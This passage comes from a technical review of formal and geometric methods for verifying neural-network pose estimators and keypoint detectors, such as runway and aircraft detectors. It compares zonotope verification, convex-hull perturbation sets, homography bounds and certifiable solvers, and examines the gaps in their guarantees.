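A failure found in a test is also conclusive, unlike a verifier's failure to find a proof. When GeoRobust finds a roll angle at which the estimated position of the aircraft is 1,000 m from the true one, engineers can run that image again, see which corner moved and retrain the network. Stored attack images can also expose a bad defence quickly. Zhang and colleagues, who designed U6DA, published a set of attacked LINEMOD images for this purpose, but passing is weak evidence because the images aren't adapted to the defence being tested.

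Theau and Ducoffe suggest searching first and then giving the most suspicious regions to an exact verifier, which would save a great deal of computation. This is an efficient way to confirm a failure, but to prove the system safe, the verifier would also have to cover the 80 percent that the search set aside.

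## Formal verification of keypoint detectors

Formal verification analyzes the whole set of perturbed images at once, instead of testing one image at a time. For a keypoint detector, the verifier computes a region that contains every heatmap the network can produce from these images. It then checks whether any heatmap in that region would put a keypoint too far from its true position.

### Enclosing every reachable heatmap

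The simplest enclosure gives every value in the network a lower and an upper limit. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a verifier that computes these intervals layer by layer. If one value lies between 0 and 2 and another between 1 and 3, their sum must lie between 1 and 5. Computing the intervals takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once.

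Intervals are often far too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't track how values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x-x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. All the cells of a heatmap depend on the same image, so treating them as independent loses a lot of information.

A zonotope keeps track of them. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of some unknowns, each between −1 and 1, and several values can share an unknown. For example, let $a$ stand for the brightness of the image, from −1 for the darkest image in the set to 1 for the brightest. Suppose the cell at the true keypoint scores $0.75+0.15a$ and a distant cell scores $0.45+0.25a$. The first score ranges from 0.60 to 0.90 and the second from 0.20 to 0.70. These ranges overlap, so intervals alone can't show that the true cell always wins. But both scores contain the same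 $a$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$(0.75+0.15a)-(0.45+0.25a)=0.30-0.10a\ \ge\ 0.20$$

The true cell therefore has the highest score by at least 0.20 at every brightness in the set. The book *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the same subtraction to prove that an image classifier always scores one class above another.

Layers that only multiply and add cause no trouble, because a zonotope describes their output exactly. The difficulty comes from activation functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive values unchanged. If a value can be either negative or positive, the ReLU's output has a bend that no straight-line formula can follow. The verifier then encloses the output in a band between two parallel lines. For an input $x$ between $l$ and $u$, the band is

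$$y=\frac{u}{u-l}\,x-\frac{ul}{2(u-l)}\,(1+e)$$

where $e$ is a new unknown between −1 and 1. With $l=-1$ and $u=3$ this becomes $y=0.75x+0.375+0.375e$. At $x=-1$ the true output is 0, but the band runs from −0.75 to 0, so the enclosure now contains values that the network can't produce.

Each ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive adds another unknown to the enclosure, along with values the network cannot produce. After dozens of layers, the enclosure can be much larger than the true reachable set. PyRAT can merge unknowns to save time, which keeps the enclosure valid but makes it looser. It can also add the conditions $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge x$, where $x$ is the ReLU's input and $y$ its output. These conditions remove some of the impossible values but make the calculation harder.

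When the enclosure is too loose to settle the question, the verifier returns "unknown". It can then divide the input set, or separate the two sides of a bend, and analyse each part. This method, called branch and bound, always gives an answer for ReLU networks given unlimited time. However, computing the exact reachable set is NP-complete, so the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

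Verification time depends on a network's depth as well as its number of parameters. In *ModelVerification.jl*, Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024) verified two image classifiers on 100 images with a black square covering part of the picture. A network with 112,000 parameters in seven layers took 94 seconds, and one with 123,000 parameters in 11 layers took 1,086 seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a yearly competition that compares the speed and scalability of verifiers on the same hardware.

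Rounding also complicates verification, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers and computers round them. PyRAT can round every limit outwards so that the proof still holds, but only on a CPU, and large networks often need a GPU. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when two scores almost tie.

### A runway detector whose keypoints may not move

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to a network that Boeing had built for automatic landing. The network finds 16 points on a runway: the four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. It has 75 layers and about 2 million parameters, and takes greyscale images reduced from 4000 by 3096 pixels to 112 by 112.

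Kouvaros and colleagues required that no perturbation in the set move any keypoint by even one cell. They gave their verifier, an extended version of VENUS, up to three hours for each of 20 images. To save time, the verifier first used fast, loose bounds to find the ReLUs whose inputs could not cross zero, then computed slower, tighter bounds only for the rest.

When brightness could shift by up to 0.05 on the network's input scale, the verifier proved 16 of the 20 images robust and found counterexamples for the other four. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, this is about 13 levels on the 0-255 pixel scale. Noise that changes each pixel independently was much harder to verify. The verifier proved all 20 images robust at a bound of 0.00000001, or a few millionths of a level. At 0.001, about a quarter of a level, it proved none, finding counterexamples for eight images and running out of time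 on 12. The noise has 12,544 free variables, compared with one for brightness, which probably explains most of the difference.

Limiting the noise to small areas around the keypoints also made proofs easier. With a bound of 0.01, the network was robust on all the images when the areas were 2 pixels wide and on none when they were 64 pixels wide.

The counterexamples may be more useful to Boeing than the proofs, because many look the same as the original image and engineers can use them to improve the network. The proofs have two gaps. The requirement compares each keypoint with the network's own output on the original image, so a keypoint that starts in the wrong place passes if it stays there. The proofs also cover only the keypoints, not the pose. In *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), an interview by SAIL, his research group at Imperial College London,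 Kouvaros named larger networks, changes to scene content, and requirements on the whole system as the next problems.

### From pose limits to a classification problem

Luo and colleagues, who include engineers at Boeing, addressed the last two of these problems in their 2024 paper. Their system estimates the pose of an airliner parked at an airport from 23 keypoints spread over the aircraft. They convert a limit on the pose error, in several steps, into a property that existing verifiers for image classifiers can check.

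First they define the perturbation set. They take an original image $X_0$ and make $n$ altered versions of it, for example with a vehicle or a person added. The set is the convex hull of these images, which means all their weighted averages:

$$S=\left\{\sum_{i=0}^{n}w_iX_i\ :\ w_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=0}^{n}w_i=1\right\}$$

If the original image has a weight of 0.7 and a copy with an added van has a weight of 0.3, their weighted average shows the van at 30 percent strength. For brightness changes, a darker and a brighter copy are enough, because their hull contains every brightness in between. ModelVerification.jl, the verifier Luo and colleagues used, accepts such a hull directly as input. A hull of five images has four free variables, whereas bounding each pixel value of a 64 by 64 colour image separately leaves 12,288.

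The second step converts the pose limits into limits on the keypoints. PnP finds the pose that minimises the sum of squared reprojection errors, $G$. When the keypoints move by a small amount $\delta v$, this minimum moves too, and the six numbers of the pose, written as $\xi$, change by approximately

$$\delta\xi\approx-G_{\xi\xi}^{-1}\,G_{\xi v}\,\delta v=M\,\delta v$$

The subscripts stand for second derivatives of $G$. With 23 keypoints, $\delta v$ has 46 entries, so $M$ has 6 rows and 46 columns. It works in the opposite direction to the matrix $H$ used by Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, which converts pose changes into keypoint shifts. If $\epsilon_i$ is the largest acceptable error in the $i$-th pose number, the keypoint errors must satisfy

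$$\left|\sum_{j=1}^{46}M_{ij}\,\delta v_j\right|\le\epsilon_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,6$$

These conditions link all the keypoints, but the verifiers available at the time could check them only separately. The third step therefore gives each coordinate its own allowance $d_j$. In the worst case, all the errors push the pose in the same direction, so the allowances have to satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{46}|M_{ij}|\,d_j\le\epsilon_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,6$$

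Many sets of allowances meet this condition. Luo and colleagues look for one that makes the product of the allowances large without making any allowance very small. A keypoint that strongly affects the pose usually gets a small allowance.

The last step turns each heatmap into a classification problem. If a keypoint may move by up to 2 cells in any direction, Luo and colleagues divide its heatmap into patches 5 cells wide, with one centred on the true keypoint, and average the scores in each patch. Each patch is then a class, and the verifier tries to prove that the correct patch has the highest average for every image in the hull.

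### Two weak links in the conversion

The real system takes the highest cell or a weighted mean over the whole heatmap rather than averaging the scores in patches, so a proof about patch averages doesn't automatically apply to it. Luo and colleagues prove that it does apply if each heatmap is symmetric around a single peak.

Without symmetry, the proof can fail. Suppose all nine cells in the correct patch score 0.5, while another patch has one cell at 0.9 and eight at 0.2. The correct patch has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.28, but the highest-scoring cell is in the other patch. Luo and colleagues tested the assumption on heatmaps from 3,000 original images and 4,000 images with added objects, and found that most were close to symmetric with one peak. None of these images were adversarial. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on human pose, targeted attacks often left a second peak at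 the true joint, which violates the assumption.

The link between keypoints and pose is also approximate, because $M$ describes only small changes. Luo and colleagues tested it by moving every keypoint by its full allowance in random directions and running PnP on the result, 5,000 times for each of 3,000 images. With pose limits of 10 degrees for each angle and 4, 4 and 20 m along the three axes, 99.90 percent of the poses stayed within the limits. With limits twice as large, 98.83 percent did. They call this share "probabilistic soundness", but it is a test result and not a proof, since even with the smaller limits about one in a thousand of the keypoint errors that the method accepts gave an unacceptable pose.

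A safety margin reduces this risk. Tightening the condition on the allowances by a factor of 1.5 kept 99.9993 percent of the poses within the original limits. However, it also lowered the verified rate from 55.0 to 16.9 percent in tests with two altered images per hull and objects placed off the aircraft.

Another test shows how strict the separate allowances are. Luo and colleagues generated random pose errors within the acceptable limits and calculated where the keypoints would appear. All the keypoints fell within their allowances in only about 3 of every 100,000 cases.

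The method was also tested on ResNet-18, which has about 12 million parameters and takes an input of 256 by 256 pixels. The altered images contained a square of 3 by 3 random pixels, and the pose limits were 15 degrees for rotation and 6, 6 and 30 m for translation. The verified rate was 93.5 percent with the squares off the aircraft and 94.0 percent with them centred on keypoints, but the average time rose from 314 to 1,572 seconds. The method can therefore handle a fairly large network if the perturbation is small and the limits are loose.

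### Checking all keypoints together

Setting a separate error limit for each keypoint rules out many harmless errors. Suppose only the spacing between two keypoints matters, and it may change by up to 4 pixels. Because the keypoints might move in opposite directions, separate limits can allow each only 2 pixels. If both move 3 pixels to the right, the spacing stays the same, but both exceed their limits. A joint limit on the difference between the two errors allows this shift.

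In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) check such joint limits directly. They compute a zonotope that contains every reachable set of 23 heatmaps, then use a solver to search it for a failure. A failure consists of a value for each of the zonotope's unknowns and one cell from each heatmap. Each cell must score at least as high as every acceptable cell for that keypoint, and together the cells must break at least one pose limit.

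Choosing the cells requires yes-or-no variables, and the scores are linear in the unknowns, so this is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem with good solvers. If the program has no solution, no reachable heatmap can break the limits, and Luo and Liu have proved the detector robust for that hull. If it has a solution, the result is "unknown", because the zonotope also contains heatmaps that the network can't produce.

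With 23 heatmaps of 64 by 64 cells, the program starts with 94,208 yes-or-no variables. Most cells can never be the highest, because their maximum possible score is below the minimum possible score of some other cell. In tests with four altered images and the loosest limits, removing these cells left an average of 53 variables, or about two per keypoint, when the objects were off the aircraft, and about 820 when they overlapped it.

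The joint method doesn't need patches or symmetric heatmaps because it works with the highest cell in each heatmap. For the same reason, its proofs don't apply to a system like DREAM, which takes a weighted average around the peak.

### Results for parked aircraft

Luo and Liu compared the joint method with the separate one from 2024 on the same network, which has about 657,000 parameters and takes a 64 by 64 input. They started from 200 images and added people, vehicles and other objects common at airports. The table gives percentages for hulls made of the original image and one altered version. "Tested" is the share of hulls in which 100 random blends all met the limits.

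| Limits on angles and position | Object off the aircraft: tested | Joint | Separate | Object on the aircraft: tested | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 100 | 99.5 | 47.5 | 100 | 95.4 | 50.0 |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 100 | 99.0 | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 0 |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100 | 71.6 | 0 | 96.3 | 64.2 | 0 |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 88.7 | 10.3 | 0 | 76.3 | 6.2 | 0 |

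The share of hulls that are actually robust lies between the verified and tested rates. With the loosest limits and an object off the aircraft, that share is between 99.5 and 100 percent. With the strictest limits, it could be anywhere from 10.3 to 88.7 percent.

These rates exclude images on which the detector failed before any change. With the strictest limits, only 97 of the 200 original images gave acceptable keypoints, and Luo and Liu could prove 10 of them robust, or 5 percent of all 200. The network's small input may be part of the problem. If resizing keeps the whole 1920 by 1200 pixel picture, each heatmap cell covers about 30 by 19 pixels of the original, so the detector can't place a keypoint very precisely.

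The separate method's zeros are weak evidence of how robust the network is. With the limits set to half their loosest values, the method also proved nothing when the only perturbation was a contrast change of up to 0.05 percent, which changes a pixel value by at most 0.13 levels. The keypoints on the original images probably already exceeded at least one separate limit, even though their combined error was acceptable.

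Luo and Liu attribute the joint method's low verification rate under strict limits to loose enclosures, but this may not be the whole explanation. With the strictest limits, it verified 8.2 percent of cases for contrast changes of up to 1 percent and 11.3 percent for changes of up to 0.05 percent. A perturbation twenty times smaller should give a much tighter enclosure, but the rate rose by only 3.1 percentage points.

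Objects on the aircraft made proofs harder, especially when the hull contained several altered images. With four altered images, the joint method's rate at the loosest limits was 97.0 percent for objects off the aircraft and 51.6 percent for objects on it. The rate for objects on the aircraft was 46.8 percent at half those limits and 1.9 percent at a tenth. Luo and Liu conclude that the network concentrates on the aircraft and is therefore more vulnerable to changes there. But at the loosest limits, all 126 overlapping cases passed the random tests, so the verifier, rather than the network, may account for much of the drop.

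Small differences between the rates mean little. With two overlapping objects, Luo and Liu verified 148 cases at the loosest limits and 150 at limits half as large, although any case that meets the stricter limits also meets the looser ones. They may have drawn different random objects for the two runs, or the solver may have stopped before finishing some cases.

At the loosest limits, the joint method took an average of 12 seconds for one object off the aircraft, compared with 8 for the separate method, and 40 seconds for one object on the aircraft, compared with 16. For four objects on the aircraft, it took 231 seconds, compared with 66. At the strictest limits with one object off the aircraft, the joint method was faster, at 9 seconds compared with 26, because the solver quickly found a possible failure and stopped. These times are from a server with two 24-core processors and eight graphics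 cards. Even 12 seconds is about 350 frames of video, so engineers can use the method to check a detector before deployment but not each frame during a landing.

Training might raise the verified rates. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a method that computes an upper bound on the training loss over the whole perturbation set and trains the network to reduce it. Adversarial training uses a lower bound instead. Networks trained on the upper bound tend to be more robust and easier to verify.

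### What the soundness theorem leaves out

Luo and Liu prove that their method is sound, so if it certifies a hull, every image in that hull gives keypoints within the joint limits. The proof assumes that the zonotope contains every reachable heatmap, and it covers only the keypoints. The joint limits come from the linear approximation of PnP, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the pose error stays below 10 degrees or 20 m.

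The earlier example of an object 10 cm wide shows how the approximation can fail. At a distance of 1 m, the object spans 60 pixels, and each pixel of error in its width changes the estimated distance by about 1.67 cm. If the object appears 3 pixels too narrow, the linear formula gives a distance error of 5.0 cm and the exact formula gives 5.3 cm. If it appears 15 pixels too narrow, the linear formula gives 25 cm, but the real error is 33 cm. A linear check with a limit of 30 cm would therefore accept a pose that exceeds it.

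Joint limits may make this problem worse. In the two-keypoint example, the joint limit allows a shared shift of 3 pixels, but it would also allow one of 300. The same happens with 23 keypoints, whose errors have 46 dimensions while the pose has only six. At least 40 independent combinations of errors therefore leave the pose unchanged in the linear formula. Only the edges of the image limit errors in these directions, so the joint limit allows large errors that seem to cancel out in the least-squares fit but would change the true PnP solution. The 2024 sampling test covered only the small separate allowances, so it does not show how well the approximation works in the rest of the larger set that joint limits allow.

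Most of the certified cases probably involve only small errors, because few cells per keypoint can have the highest value when the object is off the aircraft. Engineers could guarantee this by adding a maximum error for each keypoint to the joint limits. To turn the result into a proof about pose, they would also need to bound the difference between the linear formula and the real PnP solution within those limits.

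The formula also assumes that the system fits all the keypoints by least squares. If the software uses RANSAC to discard some of them, a small keypoint error can change which points remain, and the pose can jump in a way that $M$ doesn't describe.

### Cross-fades and real changes

Convex hulls describe changes in brightness and contrast well, because a camera can record any value between the extremes. They are also reasonable for thin fog or dust on the lens, which let part of the original scene show through.

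For solid objects, the hull is much less realistic. Suppose one altered image shows a van to the left of the aircraft and another shows it to the right. Giving each a weight of one half produces two half-transparent vans. The hull contains no image of a van in a new place, such as midway between the two, and no image with both vans fully visible, because the weights can't add up to more than 1. The only images in the hull that a camera would normally record are the original and the altered versions. An engineer could run the detector on those few images in far less time than a proof takes. Beyond those images, the proof covers only faded objects, which matter little at a real airport.

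The brightness results apply to realistic images but cover only very small changes. Luo and Liu shifted brightness by at most 2 levels out of 255 and contrast by at most 1 percent. At the loosest limits, the joint method verified 99.0 percent of cases for the 2-level shift and took 66 seconds on average, twice as long as for a 1-level shift. Theau and Ducoffe varied the contrast of their runway images much more, from 0.7 to 1.4 times normal. The U6DA attack changes pixel values by up to 16 levels and can raise one pixel while lowering the next, so its images are outside these hulls even when their average brightness stays the same.

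Adding more altered images would not make the hulls cover movement of the object or the camera. A blend of two views from different positions looks like a double exposure, and the two views have different true poses, so the blend has no single correct pose to compare the estimate with. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) similarly notes that, for learned pose estimators more generally, existing methods can verify only local robustness. A proof that covers a range of camera positions has to include a formula for how the image changes with the pose.

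## Pose bounds derived from camera and target geometry

When a camera moves in front of a flat sign, geometry determines how the image of the sign changes. Engineers can therefore describe a range of views by bounding the six numbers of the camera's pose instead of thousands of pixel values. This allows proofs about realistic changes of view, provided the engineers know the target's shape and the camera's properties.

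### Verifying a network against camera motion

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, start from one picture of a flat surface and calculate the pictures that a moving camera would take of it. A homography, a 3 by 3 matrix, maps each point in one view of a plane to its place in another. If the camera turns by $R$ and moves by $t$, the matrix is

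$$H=K\left(R-\frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}$$

where $K$ is the camera's calibration matrix, $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the plane and $d$ fixes the plane's distance. To find the value of a pixel in the new picture, software uses the inverse of $H$ to trace it back to a place in the original, then blends the pixels around that place. As the camera turns, the place slides across the original picture, so the pixel may change from black to white and then to grey.

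Network verifiers can't handle such a curve directly, so Durand and colleagues enclose it between straight line segments. They fit the segments to sampled points on the curve, then shift them outwards by the furthest the curve could extend beyond them. Calculating this distance requires a limit on how fast the pixel value can change with the camera's pose, which they derive from the formula for $H$. Theau and Ducoffe's search for the worst roll angle had no such limit. Durand and colleagues then pass the bounds on the pixel values to VENUS, the verifier that Kouvaros and colleagues used on Boeing's keypoint detector.

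The formula holds for any scene if the camera only rotates, because near and far objects then don't shift relative to each other. If the camera changes position, the formula holds only for flat surfaces such as road markings and traffic signs. Durand and colleagues also assume known lens distortion and an unobstructed view.

The tests used standard benchmark networks and 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network's answer was proved to stay correct.

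| Camera motion | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The distances in metres depend on an assumed camera height because a picture of a handwritten digit has no scale. Some of the unproved cases may be robust, because the verifier ran out of time 178 times on the traffic signs and the line segments include some pictures that no camera movement would produce. The verified rates fall quickly as the range grows. For digits under yaw, the rate drops from 76 percent at 1 degree to 25 percent at 5 degrees and zero at 10.

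Durand and colleagues also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible, which had not been trained to be robust. They verified it on 16 percent of the images for camera movements of 10 cm and on 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s moves 2.3 m between frames of 30 fps video, so these proofs cover only a small part of the motion in an approach.

All of these networks are classifiers, whose correct answer stays the same as the camera moves. For a pose estimator, the verifier would have to compare the output with a true pose that changes with the camera's motion. This seems possible because the method keeps that motion as a variable, but Durand and colleagues did not try it.

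A printed patch that lies flat on the sign follows the same homography as the sign, so engineers can verify an image that already contains the patch. A proof that starts from a clean image doesn't cover a patch added later. The homography doesn't hold for an object in front of the sign when the camera changes position, because the object and the sign then shift by different amounts in the image.

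### From an image back to the possible poses

In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff compute bounds on the pose directly, without a trained pose network. Their target consists of flat polygons with known corner coordinates, such as the digits painted on a runway. In the binary image, a pixel is on if the target overlaps it and off otherwise.

The method does most of its computation in advance. Software divides the range of possible poses into hundreds or thousands of boxes and calculates, for each box, where every corner of the target could appear in the image. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend the zonotopes used for network verification by also tracking products of the unknowns. Rotation formulas contain many such products. The software then joins the corner regions to find all the pixels that the target could turn on from any pose in the box.

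When an image arrives, the software first discards every box whose poses could not have produced it. The object in the earlier example is 10 cm wide, and the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels. If the object spans 60 pixels in the image, the software can discard a box covering distances from 1.2 to 1.3 m, where the object would span only 46 to 50 pixels.

The software then trims the remaining boxes. Within a small box, each corner's image position is a linear function of the six pose parameters, up to a known maximum error. The pixels where each corner might be therefore give linear inequalities on the pose, which together rule out part of the box. The true pose lies somewhere in the remaining parts if the assumptions about the camera, target and noise hold.

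Even a perfect image leaves some uncertainty, because pixels have a finite size. If the software locates each edge of the object to within half a pixel when it is 1 m away, the width is between 59 and 61 pixels, and the distance is between 98.4 and 101.7 cm. At 2 m, the width is between 29 and 31 pixels, and the range of possible distances widens from about 3 cm to about 13 cm.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff tested the method on 100 simulated landing poses for each of three runway markings. They also used 138 real pictures of a slow-vehicle sign, taken with an event camera, which records changes in brightness and so picks up edges well. A motion-capture system measured the true poses. The calculated set contained the true pose every time. The table gives the average size of the set as a share of all poses considered.

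| Target and images | Share of pose space left (%) | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits "30", synthetic | 0.16 | 2.81 |
| Letter R, synthetic | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| Stripes, synthetic | 0.64 | 2.10 |
| Slow-vehicle sign, raw camera images | 5.54 | 3.39 |
| Slow-vehicle sign, denoised images | 1.17 | 2.14 |

These percentages make the bounds look tighter than they are, because they measure volume in six dimensions. A set that keeps 62 percent of the range in every dimension has only $0.62^6$, or 5.7 percent, of the volume. In the sign experiment, each position coordinate had a range of 1 m, assuming the units are metres, as the setting suggests. A share of 5.54 percent could leave about 62 cm of uncertainty in each coordinate, and the 1.17 percent after denoising could leave 48 cm. The sets may not shrink equally in all dimensions, so some coordinates may be much more precise. A robot's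 controller needs the limits in centimetres and degrees, which the paper does not give.

The guarantee also depends on a noise budget, the largest number of pixels that may be wrong. For the real images, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff set it to 1 percent of the image, or 3,072 pixels, based on the noise they observed. They also assume that noise never turns off a pixel along the edge of the target. Denoising must not turn off these pixels either, since a filter that erases a faint edge could invalidate the bound.

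There is no trained network, so an attacker has no gradient to use in designing a patch. A sticker of 55 by 55 pixels inside the sign would also stay within the noise budget. But a much smaller sticker, or a branch in front of the sign, can hide part of an edge and break the assumption. The software might then discard the box that contains the true pose. If it discards every box, the robot at least gets a warning.

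A false target that looks valid is more dangerous. If somebody replaces the sign with a copy that is 10 percent smaller but otherwise identical, the copy at 1 m looks like the original at 1.11 m. The software then returns a set of poses around the wrong distance. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff acknowledge that people can manipulate the target and that bad weather can hide it. Their method can allow for uncertain target dimensions, but this widens the bounds.

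### A trained estimator with an error bound

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate the pose and a second, untrained model to bound the error of that estimate. The second model, called the geometric generative model, takes a pose and generates the binary image that the camera would record. It has the structure of a neural network, but its weights come from the camera's focal length and the target's corner coordinates.

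The model first calculates where each corner of the target appears in the image. For every pixel, it then checks whether the pixel lies on the same side of all the edges of a polygon, which means that it is inside. If $a_i$ is positive on one side of edge $i$ and negative on the other, the pixel is inside when

$$\sum_i|a_i|-\left|\sum_i a_i\right|=0$$

Ordinary ReLUs can calculate these absolute values. The model finally combines the polygons into one picture.

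Santa Cruz and colleagues train the pose network on pictures from this model, so they know the correct pose for each one. They then test it on a regular grid of poses and record the largest error, $\epsilon$. To extend the result to poses between the grid points, they use limits on how fast the image changes with the pose, $L_G$, and how fast the network's answer changes with the image, $L_N$. Their bound is

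$$\text{pose error}\ \le\ (\delta+\eta)(L_GL_N+1)+\epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the grid spacing and $\delta$ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. The bound holds because every pose is close to a grid point where the error is known. From that grid point to the pose, the true pose changes by at most $\eta$, and $L_G$ and $L_N$ limit how much the estimated pose can change.

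One target was a slow-vehicle sign measuring about 36 by 41 cm. The grid points were 50 mm and 5 degrees apart, and the largest errors on the grid were 375 mm in position and 16.0 degrees in rotation. With $L_GL_N=0.165$ and $\delta=0$, the bound on the position error is $50\times1.165+375=434$ mm, slightly more than the sign's longer side. The bound on the rotation error is 21.8 degrees.

For a small copy of a runway marking, the bounds were 2,033 mm and 31.5 degrees. These are too wide to be useful, because a program that ignored the image and always reported the centre of the permitted range of poses would be wrong by at most about 1,640 mm and 20 degrees.

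The trained estimator was also less accurate than a geometric method on most images of the sign. On 20,000 synthetic images, its median position error was 57.3 mm, compared with 3.7 mm for a standard flat-target method combined with RANSAC. However, the geometric method gave a usable answer for only 83.7 percent of the images, and its rotation error reached 66 degrees, compared with 11.5 degrees for the estimator. The sign looks the same after a 120-degree turn, so a geometric method can easily choose the wrong orientation.

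Every error in these tests was within the bound, but this is weak evidence for the theorem. Santa Cruz and colleagues drew the test poses from the same grid they used to find $\epsilon$, so no error could exceed it. They also estimated $\delta$ from grid poses alone, and got $\delta=0$ because all the grid images were different. The true value must be above zero, because movements much smaller than a pixel often leave the image unchanged.

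The limit $L_G$ is a more serious problem. In a binary image, even a tiny movement can switch a pixel from off to on, so no finite rate can describe the change. The proof needs an extra term for these jumps, and until somebody adds it, the sign's 434 mm bound is an estimate rather than a proven limit. The reported product $L_GL_N=0.165$ also looks too low, since an accurate estimator should change its answer by about 1 mm for each millimetre the camera moves. A product of 1 would raise the bound from 434 to 475 mm.

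#### Finding the target among other objects

The estimator always returns a pose, even if the target is not in the image, so Santa Cruz and colleagues add a detector that checks the answer. It generates images for a fine grid of poses within the error bound around the estimated pose and compares them with the camera image. If one matches exactly, the detector reports that the target is present. The proof that the grid is fine enough relies on the same doubtful rate $L_G$. For noisy images, the detector accepts a near match, and the guarantee then holds only if no other object looks similar enough to pass.

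Other objects in the picture would prevent a match, so the system divides the range of poses into cells and makes a mask for each. The mask keeps every pixel that the target could turn on from a pose in that cell and deletes the rest. The detector then examines each masked picture. This works if the mask for the correct cell leaves little of the background.

In a test with a real event camera and the runway marking, the system used 27 cells and 1,320 frames. In the 12 frames shown in the paper, the masks removed the background and left the marking. But the camera's position varied by only 20 cm in each of two directions, so a bound of about 2 m would be almost useless for judging the accuracy of these estimates.

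The noise budget limits the number of changed pixels but not their arrangement, so it formally covers a small patch. If $m$ pixels change, the error bound grows by $L_N\sqrt{m}$. A 60-by-60-pixel patch therefore adds $60L_N$, whatever its pattern. The bound does not apply to changes that exceed the budget. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large object in front of the target, or a lighting change across the whole image, can exceed it.

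### What the engineers have to know in advance

A small calibration error can put the true pose outside a narrow bound. Suppose the focal length is 606 pixels but the software uses 600. It then underestimates every distance by about 1 percent, which is 1 cm at 1 m and 20 m at 2 km. Better image processing can't remove this error. *Perception with Guarantees* allows for a range of focal lengths, which widens the bounds, but engineers still have to choose a range that contains the true value.

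Traffic signs and runway markings suit these methods because published standards specify their shapes. A robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects has no such specifications. Engineers could attach a flat marker to each object, but they would then have to guarantee that the marker stays in place.

The camera's output also has to be converted into a clean binary image. In the event-camera experiments, Santa Cruz and colleagues collected brightness changes into 100-millisecond frames and averaged ten of them. If the frames follow one another without overlap, each image takes a second to record, during which a moving robot changes its pose. The calculations in *Perception with Guarantees* took another two to three seconds per image, although a faster implementation could reduce this. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can also return a set of possible poses. Their guarantee is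 weaker, but they don't require a complete model of the image.

### Solvers that prove the best fit

Certifiable solvers instead prove that no other pose fits the given keypoints better. PnP can have several local minima, poses that fit better than all similar poses but not necessarily better than all others, and an ordinary solver may stop at one of them. A certifiable solver also calculates a lower bound on the fitting error of every possible pose, usually by solving a simpler version of the problem. If the error of the pose it has found equals this bound, that pose is the best possible fit.

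*SDPRLayers* (2024) lists uses of this approach in sensor calibration, mapping and the alignment of several sets of points. *Following a Unique Path* (2026) presents a faster way to check solutions when some of the points are wrong.

A pose can fit the detected keypoints perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a network finds the four corners of a square marker exactly but labels each one as the next corner clockwise. The four points then fit a marker rotated 90 degrees from its true orientation with zero reprojection error, and a certifiable solver correctly proves that no pose fits better. An adversarial patch that shifts all the keypoints consistently has the same effect. It doesn't violate the solver's assumptions, because the solver's guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the keypoints.

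Talak, Peng and Carlone (2022) warn in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation* that these solvers can fail without notice when the feature detector makes large errors. Their system, C-3PO, estimates an object's pose from 3D points measured by a depth sensor. It adjusts the detected keypoints to improve the fit, then checks whether the object's 3D model, placed at the estimated pose, agrees with the measured points, and whether those points are enough to determine a single pose. If both checks pass, the theory guarantees that the estimate is within a chosen distance of the true pose.

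The uniqueness check matters when part of the object is hidden. In one example, the visible points of a cap fitted more than one pose, and C-3PO flagged its answer as unconfirmed. The check should also reject a plain square plate, because it gives the same depth points after a 90-degree turn.

A network trained only in simulation performed poorly on real depth data, so Talak and colleagues trained it further on the outputs that passed the first check. In many cases, the share that passed rose to nearly 100 percent.

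If an attack shifts only the keypoints, for example by 5 cm, the model no longer lines up with the measured points and the first check should fail. An attack that also changes the depth data could pass both checks, because false points that form the right shape 5 cm from the real object would match the model and could determine a single pose.

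## Statistical guarantees from randomised smoothing and conformal prediction

Statistical methods need only the pose system's outputs, so they also work on a large network combined with cropping, RANSAC and PnP. Verifiers, by contrast, need the network's weights, and geometric bounds need an exact model of the target. Randomised smoothing runs the system on many noisy copies of an image and limits how far an attacker can move the combined result. Conformal prediction measures the system's errors on images with known poses and uses those errors to set error margins for new images.

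### The median of many noisy copies

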